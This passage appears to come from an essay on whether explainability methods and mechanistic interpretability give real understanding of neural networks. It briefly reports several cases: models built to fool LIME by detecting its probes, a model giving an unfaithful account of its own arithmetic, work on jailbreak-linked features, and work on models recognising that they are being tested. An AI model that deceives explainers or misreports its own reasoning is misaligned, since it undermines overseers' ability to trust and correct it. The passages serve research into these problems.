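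where *P* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *n* the amount of gas, *T* the temperature and *R* a constant. The terms with *B* and *C* correct for the effects of molecules on each other, and the ideal gas law drops them. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and normal pressure, the *B* term is only about −0.005. If someone squeezes the gas into a fiftieth of the volume, it becomes −0.25. So a physicist can learn from the more accurate equation that the interactions hardly matter in the first case and matter a lot in the second.

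This seems right about what justifies the ideal gas law, since someone who had no idea how large the missing terms were wouldn't know she could drop them. Sullivan adds that the law is still worth keeping, because it separates what matters from what doesn't more clearly than the longer equation.

A simplification can also distort something that matters. Sullivan describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, but nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This made the calculations easier but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers had to remove the simplification.

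### Fitting a simple model to a complicated one

A surrogate model is a simple model built to imitate a complex one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used method called LIME, which builds a new surrogate for each output that someone wants to explain. For an image or a text, it works like this:

1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise, such as words or patches of a photograph.
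2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the original model on each copy and record its output.
4. Give copies that are closer to the original input more weight.
5. Find the weighted sum of a few parts that best matches the recorded outputs.

The weights in this sum are the explanation. A doctor might learn that sneezing and a headache counted towards a diagnosis of flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it.

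In symbols, if *f* is the original model and *x* the input, LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here *z* is an altered copy and *z′* is a list of the parts it still contains. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as *z* gets further from the input *x*, so $\mathcal{L}$ mostly measures errors near *x*. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps the surrogate simple. In the version for text, the penalty is zero if *g* uses at most *K* words and infinite otherwise.

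LIME can expose faults that are not apparent from a test score. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of new messages correctly. LIME's explanation for one message gave large weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Even an imperfect explanation was enough to show that the program would fail on messages from other sources.

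A calculation with two numbers instead of words shows where surrogates go wrong. Suppose a model multiplies its inputs, so that $f = x_1 x_2$. If $x_1$ is a debt in tens of thousands of pounds and $x_2$ is an interest rate in per cent, then *f* is the yearly interest in hundreds of pounds. A customer who owes £10,000 at 3% is at the point (1, 3) and pays £300 a year. From there, raising $x_1$ by 1 adds 3 to *f*, and raising $x_2$ by 1 adds 1, so the linear surrogate is

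$$g = 3 + 3(x_1 - 1) + (x_2 - 3)$$

| Debt and rate | Point | True value *f* | Surrogate *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| £11,000 at 3.1% | (1.1, 3.1) | 3.41 | 3.40 |
| £30,000 at 3% | (3, 3) | 9 | 9 |
| £30,000 at 1% | (3, 1) | 3 | 7 |

The error, $f - g$, is exactly $(x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 3)$. It is zero whenever only one input changes, so the surrogate correctly predicts the effect of any change to the debt alone or the rate alone, however large. It fails when both change a lot. It also doesn't show that the size of the debt matters more when the rate is high. For a customer at (3, 1), the weights are reversed, with 1 for the debt and 3 for the rate. "The debt matters three times as much as the rate" is therefore true only near the first customer, although both customers pay £300.

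The explanation also depends on how LIME makes the copies. If it changed both numbers slightly and evenly in all directions, its best fit would approach *g*. But if it removed an input by setting it to zero, the interest would drop to zero whichever input it removed, so the debt and the rate would get equal weights. Both results are correct, but the first describes the effect of small changes to the inputs and the second describes the effect of removing one.

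LIME makes its copies at random, so two runs can also give different weights for the same output. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty that fitting a surrogate introduces.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no list of patches can explain a program that classifies photographs as "retro" because of their brownish tint. They also accept that a linear surrogate may be unfaithful if the model is very non-linear even close to the input. LIME can at least estimate how well the surrogate matches the model on the altered copies, and warn the user if the match is poor.

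### Rudin's case for models people can read

Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, she argues, people could use the explanation instead of the model. So any explanation simpler than the model must be inaccurate for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user who can't tell when the other 10% occurs has no good reason to trust it in any particular case.

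An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race was a factor in the simple model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the simple model could use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS had calculated from age and criminal history.

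For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends models that are simple enough to understand without a separate explanation. She reports that three rules about a person's age and number of past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks enter each of 130 items wrongly 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

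$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%$$

Rudin also denies that simple models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. The team could interpret the results, so it found errors in the data, and this improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

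This is a strong argument for replacing the bank's network with a short list of rules if the rules predict repayment equally well. The argument is weaker for models that handle photographs or language, because nobody has a short list of rules that can recognise a husky or translate a letter. Rudin does think that designers can build some interpretability into image classifiers without losing accuracy.

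Her claim that explanations must be wrong also needs a qualification, because an explanation that is wrong for some inputs may be right about the input in question. The surrogate for yearly interest is wrong by £400 at one point but exactly right about what would happen if the first customer borrowed more at the same rate. Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded that an explanation usually can't be faithful everywhere, and asked only that it be faithful near the input. Users need to be able to tell how far they can rely on such an explanation.

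### Explanations as idealizations

Will Fleisher defended methods like LIME in 2022 by comparing them to idealized science. He accepts that a surrogate calculates its answers differently from the original model and sometimes gives different ones. But the same is true of the ideal gas law and real gases, and learning the law still helps people understand gases. So these differences alone don't show that surrogates fail to provide understanding.

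Fleisher thinks LIME has the same three benefits as good idealizations. Its explanations are simple enough for people to use. It marks some features as irrelevant by giving them a weight of zero, just as Strevens's physicist sets the forces between molecules to zero. And it picks out one causal pattern among many, the effect of small changes to the input, which is often what an applicant or a developer wants to know.

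The comparison with irrelevant forces is the weakest part of this defence. LIME can give a feature no weight because the feature makes no difference or because the limit of *K* features left no room for it, and the user sees a zero in either case. If LIME could use only one input to explain the yearly interest, it would keep the debt and drop the rate, even though changing the rate would change the payment.

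A physicist also knows roughly at what pressures the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate, but an applicant who sees a LIME explanation usually doesn't know where it becomes inaccurate. Fleisher's argument still refutes the claim that surrogates can never provide understanding, though he admits that current methods often give conflicting explanations and may succeed only rarely.

Sullivan therefore asks how to tell a good idealization from a deceptive one. She starts with the purpose of the explanation, then asks which kind of idealization suits that purpose, how to test whether it succeeds, and whether users know what the explanation leaves out. If the purpose is to find what made the difference to a decision, as in Strevens's theory, she suggests several possible tests. Let *b* be the original model and *e* the explanation's model:

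- *Map* requires that $e(x) = b(x)$ for every input *x*.
- *Elimination* requires that *b* give the same decision after someone removes any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
- *Prob* requires only that one of these rules hold with a probability above some threshold.

*Map* is too strict for a surrogate meant to work only near one input, and passing it wouldn't prove that the surrogate uses the same features as the model. *Elimination* comes closer to what people want to know, but Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests it. Testing it would also be laborious, because 20 features that an explanation treats as irrelevant can be removed in more than a million combinations. A network also needs a value for every input, so the tester would have to choose a replacement for any feature she removed, such as income.

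Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail as idealizations. SHAP uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the features. In a 2019 comparison, the best method agreed with the original model about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that made both methods give misleading explanations. LIME's altered copies tend to look different from real data, so a dishonest developer can make a model that detects them and gives innocuous outputs for them. The explanation then leaves out the feature that mattered most in the real decisions.

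Sullivan also criticizes counterfactual explanations, which give a small change that would have reversed a decision. One example is the loan officer's statement that the bank would have approved the loan if the man's debts had been below £9,000. Such statements come directly from the original model, so they can be perfectly true. But a method that offers only changes an applicant can make will never mention his age, even if his age counted most against him. Sullivan thinks this omission is acceptable in advice about getting a loan, as long as the bank doesn't present the advice as the reason for the refusal.

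She suggests using several methods together as a possible remedy, as chemists do with two incompatible models of how atoms bond. Slack's attacks designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP, although those designed for SHAP also affected LIME. Developers could use the combination to look for faults, but they would need a way to decide between conflicting explanations. For a loan applicant, several explanations may only be confusing.

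### Saliency maps and scrambled networks

Saliency maps, which Sullivan suggested as a rough check on what a network relies on, come in several kinds. The simplest uses the gradient. If *S* is a network's score for "bird" and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel *i*, the map gives that pixel the value

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

which is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets brighter. In the interest example, the gradient at (1, 3) is 3 for the debt and 1 for the rate, the same as the surrogate's weights. Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, which here gives 3 for both.

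Researchers often judged saliency maps by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until every layer was random. In a separate run, they randomized only one layer at a time. A map that stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned can't explain what the network learned.

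They did this with a large network for classifying photographs and with smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of scrambling the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the score to each pixel | Map changed |
| GradCAM | Gradients in a late layer, which mark broad regions | Map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values dropped at each layer | Almost no change |
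| Guided GradCAM | The two previous maps multiplied together | Almost no change |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Gradient, or an average of gradients, multiplied by the input | Still looked similar, but positive and negative values were mixed up |

Adebayo and colleagues also trained new networks on images of digits and clothes with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise them, as in Zhang's experiment. The gradient maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation's maps changed too, but they still marked most of the digit, so someone looking at them might not notice that the network had learned nothing useful.

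Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network. Nadia's tool has this fault, so it marked the mole's ragged border correctly only by luck. Multiplying the gradient by the input causes a related problem. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is, and the digit always stands out.

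The test can rule out a method for some purposes, but passing it doesn't prove that a map is correct, because random changes to the network would also change a map that depended on the parameters in a misleading way. Failing isn't always decisive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images. The pictures made for its experiments contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation marked the right object for the trained networks and gave a visibly different map for a random one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. One likely reason the results differ is that in a picture of a single object, a method that traces outlines and a method that finds the relevant object will mark much the same pixels.

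Even a map that marks the right place doesn't show what the network does with it. Rudin shows a picture of a dog with a map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and an almost identical map for "transverse flute". A developer who saw only the first might think the network had recognised the dog's face, but the second marks the same face as evidence for a flute. Similarly, Nadia couldn't tell from a map marking the mole's border whether the network was responding to the border's shape or its colour.

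### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Developers still use the scrambling test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, an image classifier designed so that people can see, on a map, how much each patch of an image contributes. When its developers scrambled the parameters layer by layer, the rank correlation between the new maps and the originals was low, meaning that they ordered the parts of the image differently. By another measure of correlation, the maps were more similar. This is evidence that HiT's maps reflect what the network has learned, but only modest evidence, because the developers were testing their own design. It doesn't show that such maps are reliable for other networks.

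Other recent work is about how explanations can mislead the people who read them. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, distinguishes intentional deception from unintentional deception, which can result from a method's limits or the reader's biases. An explanation shortened by leaving out a feature can therefore mislead people even if everyone involved is honest. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that even explanations that follow best practice can deceive, because people tend to trust a system too much once it seems transparent. They demonstrated this in a user study.

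A more accurate explanation isn't necessarily more useful. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) examines explanations from a system that identifies fake product reviews. Explanations that stayed close to the system's workings risked seeming opaque or arbitrary to users. Those modelled on how people explain things seemed useful and persuasive, but could be only loosely connected to what the system had done. So a designer who chooses the explanation users like best still has to check it against the model, for example by deleting the phrase the explanation cites and seeing whether the system still classifies the review as fake.

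## Understanding a network from its internal workings

Surrogates and saliency maps relate a model's outputs to its inputs and mostly leave out the steps in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the computations inside a trained network. They usually look for a circuit, a part of the network that can produce some behaviour more or less by itself, and then try to work out what each piece of the circuit computes.

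If they succeed, they should be able to say what would happen if someone changed one part of a network, as Cara can for hay fever. They have come closest with very small networks that do arithmetic.

### A network that adds on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a clock with 12 hours. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

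Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. It treats each number as an angle:

1. It turns *a* and *b* into points on a circle, with coordinates (cos *wa*, sin *wa*) and (cos *wb*, sin *wb*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, where the whole number *k* sets the frequency.
2. It combines these coordinates into the point for the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
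$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. It scores each possible answer *c* by how close the point for *c* is to the point for the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

4. It does this for several frequencies, adds up the scores and gives the answer with the highest total.

If *p* = 5, *a* = 3, *b* = 4 and *w* = 2π/5, each number is 72° further round the circle than the one before. The sum is 7, which wraps around to 2.

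| Answer *c* | Angle *w*(7 − *c*) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 504° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 432° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 360° | 1 |
| 3 | 288° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 |

The network never has to subtract 5, because a point that turns through 360° is back where it started.

One frequency is enough when *p* = 5. But with *p* = 113 and *k* = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a little noise could cause a mistake. The network mainly used five frequencies, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores −1.97.

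### Testing the account by removing parts

An algorithm that gives the right answers may not be the one the network uses. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced or removed ("ablated") parts of the network and measured the effect on its error.

Short formulas, each with sines and cosines of a single frequency, closely matched 433 of the 512 units in the network's main hidden layer. Replacing those units with their formulas raised the error by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the error much larger, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. The units affect the output almost entirely through ten combinations of their values, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Without these ten, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same probability.

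This is very good evidence for the account, because discarding everything the account leaves out would be unlikely to make the network more accurate if the account had missed something important. The account also comes close to Strevens's ideal of an explanation that contains only what makes a difference.

Someone who grasps the algorithm can also answer new questions about it. Suppose an engineer removes every frequency from the network except *k* = 14. Since 14 × 8 = 112, which is one short of a full turn of 113, an answer wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while an answer wrong by 1 scores only 0.71. So she should expect the damaged network to be wrong by 8 more often than by 1. Because she can foresee this without running the network, the algorithm is intelligible to her by de Regt's criterion.

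Nanda and colleagues also used the algorithm to study the training. They measured how well the network did at each stage with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did on its training examples without them. The algorithm developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. So a researcher could see the algorithm forming before it affected the test score. But the measures require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when the improvement will come. They also say the analysis took a lot of manual work for one simple task.

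Later researchers have extended the account to other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in an image-generating network that does the sums with pictures of numbers. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the algorithm to redesign the network and predicts that a network with less freedom to memorise will skip the long delay.

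Multiplication seemed less intelligible, because earlier analyses found that networks used every frequency for it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this result to the method of analysis. Every number from 1 to 4 is a power of 2 on a clock with five hours, since 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4 and 2³ = 8, which wraps around to 3. To multiply 3 by 4, a network can add their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. Exponents wrap around at 4, so 5 becomes 1, and the answer is 2¹ = 2. Multiplication is then addition on a circle of exponents, and the network needs only a few of that circle's frequencies. So a network may be opaque to researchers because they are describing it in the wrong terms.

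### The same task, a different algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can add in another way. They worked with *p* = 59 and called the algorithm from the earlier study the Clock. In the algorithm they called the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the points for *a* and *b*, and finds the answer from the slice of the circle that contains it. The score for an answer *c* becomes

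$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor shrinks as *a* and *b* get further apart on the circle, because their midpoint moves towards the centre, where the slices meet. With *p* = 5 and *w* = 2π/5, three pairs that all add up to 2 show the difference:

| Sum | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.81 |
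| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.31 |

Both algorithms still choose 2 every time, because the extra factor is the same for every *c*. So nobody could tell from the answers alone which algorithm produced them.

Zhong and colleagues could tell the Clock and the Pizza apart by examining the scores and by intervening on the networks. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, and it can also multiply values, which the Clock requires. In a network with its attention held constant, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from one circle, and the Clock formula for about 75%. When the researchers removed all but one circle from this network, it got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely for certain differences between *a* and *b*. In a network with ordinary attention, accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

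A researcher who understood the Clock and assumed that every network adds this way would be like Claudius at the burning house. She would be right about the network she had studied but wrong about how damage would affect one that adds differently. Small changes to the design can change which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues saw networks switch abruptly between the Clock and the Pizza as they varied the width and the strength of attention. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others did something more complicated.

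*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a more abstract description that covers such variants. This may be the deeper explanation of why all these networks add correctly, because it leaves out differences that don't affect the answer. But a researcher who wants to know which sums will fail when she removes a circle needs those differences.

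### Tracing circuits in a language model

Language models are much harder to study, partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, addresses this with a replacement model. The replacement is trained to imitate the original, but has 30 million "features" in place of the units in many of its layers. Each feature is active only occasionally, often in response to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

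For a given prompt, the researchers trace how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output, and draw the results as a graph. Since the graph describes the replacement model, they treat it as a hypothesis about the original. They test it by suppressing or adding features in the original model and checking whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts.

For the prompt 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

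This is the school method, which doesn't match the graph. But the graph is incomplete, so carrying may still have happened somewhere in the model. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to do sums and to explain them through separate processes. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses circuit tracing to look for such mismatches in written reasoning.

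An experiment on a list of references gives better evidence for the last-digit path. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active there, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of a journal. The journal had started around 1960, so the model could get the year by adding 36 to 1959, and it predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The model's own account of how it adds gives no basis for predicting this change.

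The two-path account can also be tested without special tools. If the estimate of the size is too low, the model should get the last digit right but be wrong by 10, answering 85 instead of 95. Forgetting to carry the 1 would produce the same mistake. But sums like 32 + 41 require no carrying, so frequent errors of 10 on them would favour the two-path account over a failure to carry.

Other interventions worked too. The model answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, but it answered Sacramento when the researchers replaced its Texas features with California features. When it wrote rhyming couplets, features for a possible last word of a line were sometimes active before it started that line. The researchers inserted features for a different word in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

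These examples are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they found only a small part of what the model was doing. Some interventions also failed. For example, switching on features for unfamiliar names didn't make the model say it couldn't answer a question about Michael Jordan. So a researcher who has traced a prompt can often predict how a few specific changes inside the model will affect its response, but for most prompts she has no satisfying account of what the model is doing.

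Researchers have since worked on two causes of this poor coverage. First, the original graphs took the model's attention patterns as given, so they couldn't explain why information moved from one word to another. A follow-up in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds this explanation and confirms some hypotheses that the company couldn't test before. Second, people had to read examples of text to decide what each feature stood for, which took a lot of work. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this by having language models write and score descriptions of groups of features. It also found groups of features in Llama 3.1 8B that were responsible for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give harmful advice it would normally refuse to give.

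### Swapping a spider for an ant

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which studies newer models with a different tool. The tool, which they call the Jacobian lens, estimates what a model's internal values at one layer dispose it to write, now or later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the values at layer $\ell$ and position *t* in the text, the researchers calculate

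$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

which is the effect of a small change at that layer on the last layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts and over all positions *t′* from *t* onwards. The simplest saliency maps also use a gradient, but for one input and one output. Averaging over many texts picks out what a pattern of values generally leads the model to write. The model's own last step then converts the result into a ranked list of words.

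In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A meaningless change would hardly ever produce the expected answer, so the patterns do affect the model's reasoning. But anyone who predicted that every swap would work would have been wrong at least 30% of the time.

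In a harder test, the researchers made the same kind of swap in prompts that asked different questions about the same thing, such as the capital, language and continent of France. This worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may not capture how it represents them. Yet when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list at successively later layers.

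A researcher also needs to know what a change inside a model *won't* affect. To look for such cases, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. The researchers had expected this kind of difference based on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its information widely available for reasoning and speech. They take no position on whether language models have experiences.

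They concede that it isn't always obvious in advance which tasks depend on these patterns. The patterns also account for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's values, and Anthropic says they play no part in most of what a language model does, such as using correct grammar. The lens therefore helps researchers understand some intermediate steps fairly well, but not how the model computes them in much depth. For example, finding that "spider" leads to 8 doesn't explain how the model got from webs to spiders. Outside confirmation has begun on a small scale. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces an example on an open model.

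### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Khalifa thinks a person who understands something must be able to rule out rival explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability rule out rivals. They used networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

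Many different circuits inside this network computed XOR perfectly on their own, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. The researchers also started from possible algorithms and looked for them in the network. For example, a network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, or by checking whether only the left input is 1 or only the right one is. To test whether a network uses an algorithm, researchers copy part of its activity from a run on one input into a run on another, and see whether the output changes as it would under that algorithm. Two incompatible algorithms passed this test perfectly in the same network, each in several places.

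This is more troubling than finding several theories that fit the same observations, because the test already uses interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simpler example that shows how part of the problem arises, and how to fix that part. A network copies its input *X* into two places, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Removing *A* or *B* alone leaves the output correct. So "it uses only *A*", "it uses only *B*" and "it uses both" all pass the test of reproducing the network's behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit makes matters worse, because it rules out the true explanation, that the network uses both.

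Changing one place at a time in the complete network rules out both "only *A*" and "only *B*". Forcing *A* to 0 when *X* is 1 leaves the output at 1, which contradicts "only *A*". Forcing *A* to 1 when *X* is 0 changes the output to 1, which contradicts "only *B*".

Large models have rival circuits too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that circuits that share few parts can reproduce the same behaviour, because the number of possible circuits grows so fast that some must score nearly the same. How often this happens in practice has to be measured. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the groups of neurons that a researcher would report, in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

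Other work shows how much the result can depend on the researcher's choices. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples used to find a circuit with others that mean the same can produce a substantially different circuit. The paper proposes a method with stability guarantees. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard procedure averages over all the examples of a task, so it returns one circuit even if the model handles some examples differently from others.

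Some of these differences may be harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a circuit stays faithful to the network if someone rewrites its internal variables in other coordinates or adds a variable that does nothing. These descriptions differ only as a weather map in Celsius differs from one in Fahrenheit. The title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests a more general reply, that different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven analysis choices, each defensible either way, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

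A difference between two explanations is harmless if they agree about every intervention, because someone who grasps either one can foresee the same things. If they disagree about an intervention, researchers can carry it out to test the explanations, as Zhong and colleagues did when they isolated a single circle. The difference is dangerous when the explanations disagree about an intervention that nobody has thought of, because a researcher may then have the right explanation only because she happened to find that circuit first.

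Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. Researchers could stop requiring a single explanation and accept any that lets them predict and control the network. They could also adopt stricter criteria or require several kinds of evidence at once. Accepting more than one explanation is reasonable for someone who wants to make one specific change to a model and can check the result, but it is riskier for someone who wants to know what the model will do after a change she can't test first.

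### Full and partial reverse engineering

Nanda, who led the work on the addition network, no longer aims to understand whole models in this way. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that his team at Google DeepMind now chooses problems that matter for safety and where it can measure progress with today's models.

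The team's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends working on a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for the real goal. It advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as reading the model's written reasoning, and to invent new ones only if those fail. Nanda cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that someone is testing it. In that work, steering, a simple method that adds a pattern to the model's internal values, was more effective than complex methods.

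A researcher who steers a model learns that adding the pattern changes the behaviour. This is causal knowledge, but it is shallow, like the cook's knowledge that onions make her eyes water. The researcher may not know why the pattern has this effect or what else it changes. Someone who grasps the Clock, by contrast, can work out the effects of many changes before trying any of them.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this approach will lose sight of understanding altogether. If interpretability has to compete on a task with methods that ignore a model's internal workings, the research that scores well will survive, whether or not it explains anything. A reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

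The addition network supports these critics to some extent. Nobody needs a transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, so the study would have looked pointless on most practical measures, yet it remains one of the clearest examples of what understanding a network could be. Newton and Darwin are weaker evidence, because people remember them for succeeding, and plenty of other research without a practical aim has led nowhere. Nanda's team also has a good reason for its choice, because two years after the work on addition, a large team with purpose-built tools got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the language-model prompts it studied, and even that insight was partial.

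The two sides are closer than the word "pivot" implies. The post accepts that research driven by curiosity can be very effective, provided researchers limit their time on it and then test their findings on a proxy task. The two sides still disagree about how soon a finding about a model's insides should have to prove useful.

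## Testing whether a person understands a model

An engineer who has studied a network for months may feel sure that she understands it. If Zagzebski is right that anyone who understands something also understands that they do, the engineer could check just by reflecting. Zagzebski even thinks that someone troubled by sceptical doubts can trust apparent understanding more than almost any other state of mind. Pritchard's view is milder. He accepts that understanding requires truth, which reflection can't guarantee, but thinks a person who understands can always give good grounds for the beliefs involved.

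Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, replies that people can't tell from the inside whether they have the facts right or whether their evidence is representative. Suppose an auditor learns that the bank's network approved 83 of 100 tenants and 37 of 100 homeowners, and concludes that it favours tenants. For small loans, it approved 81 of 90 tenants and all 10 homeowners. For large loans, it approved 2 of 10 tenants and 27 of 90 homeowners. Homeowners did better at both sizes, and tenants did better overall only because most of them asked for small loans. The auditor couldn't discover this by reflecting on the totals.

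Grimm also denies that people who understand something can always give their grounds. In one experiment he cites, a bean bag flew out from behind a screen, and infants of 7 to 10 months looked longer if the screen then came away and nobody was there. He concludes that they understood someone must have thrown the bag, although they couldn't have said so. It is debatable whether this is understanding or just expectation, but the example of the mechanic who can no longer speak supports the same conclusion.

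He does accept that understanding is transparent in one sense, because a person who understands can see through the actual situation to what would happen if it were different. If so, a tester should give more weight to people's answers to what-if questions than to how confident or articulate they are.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

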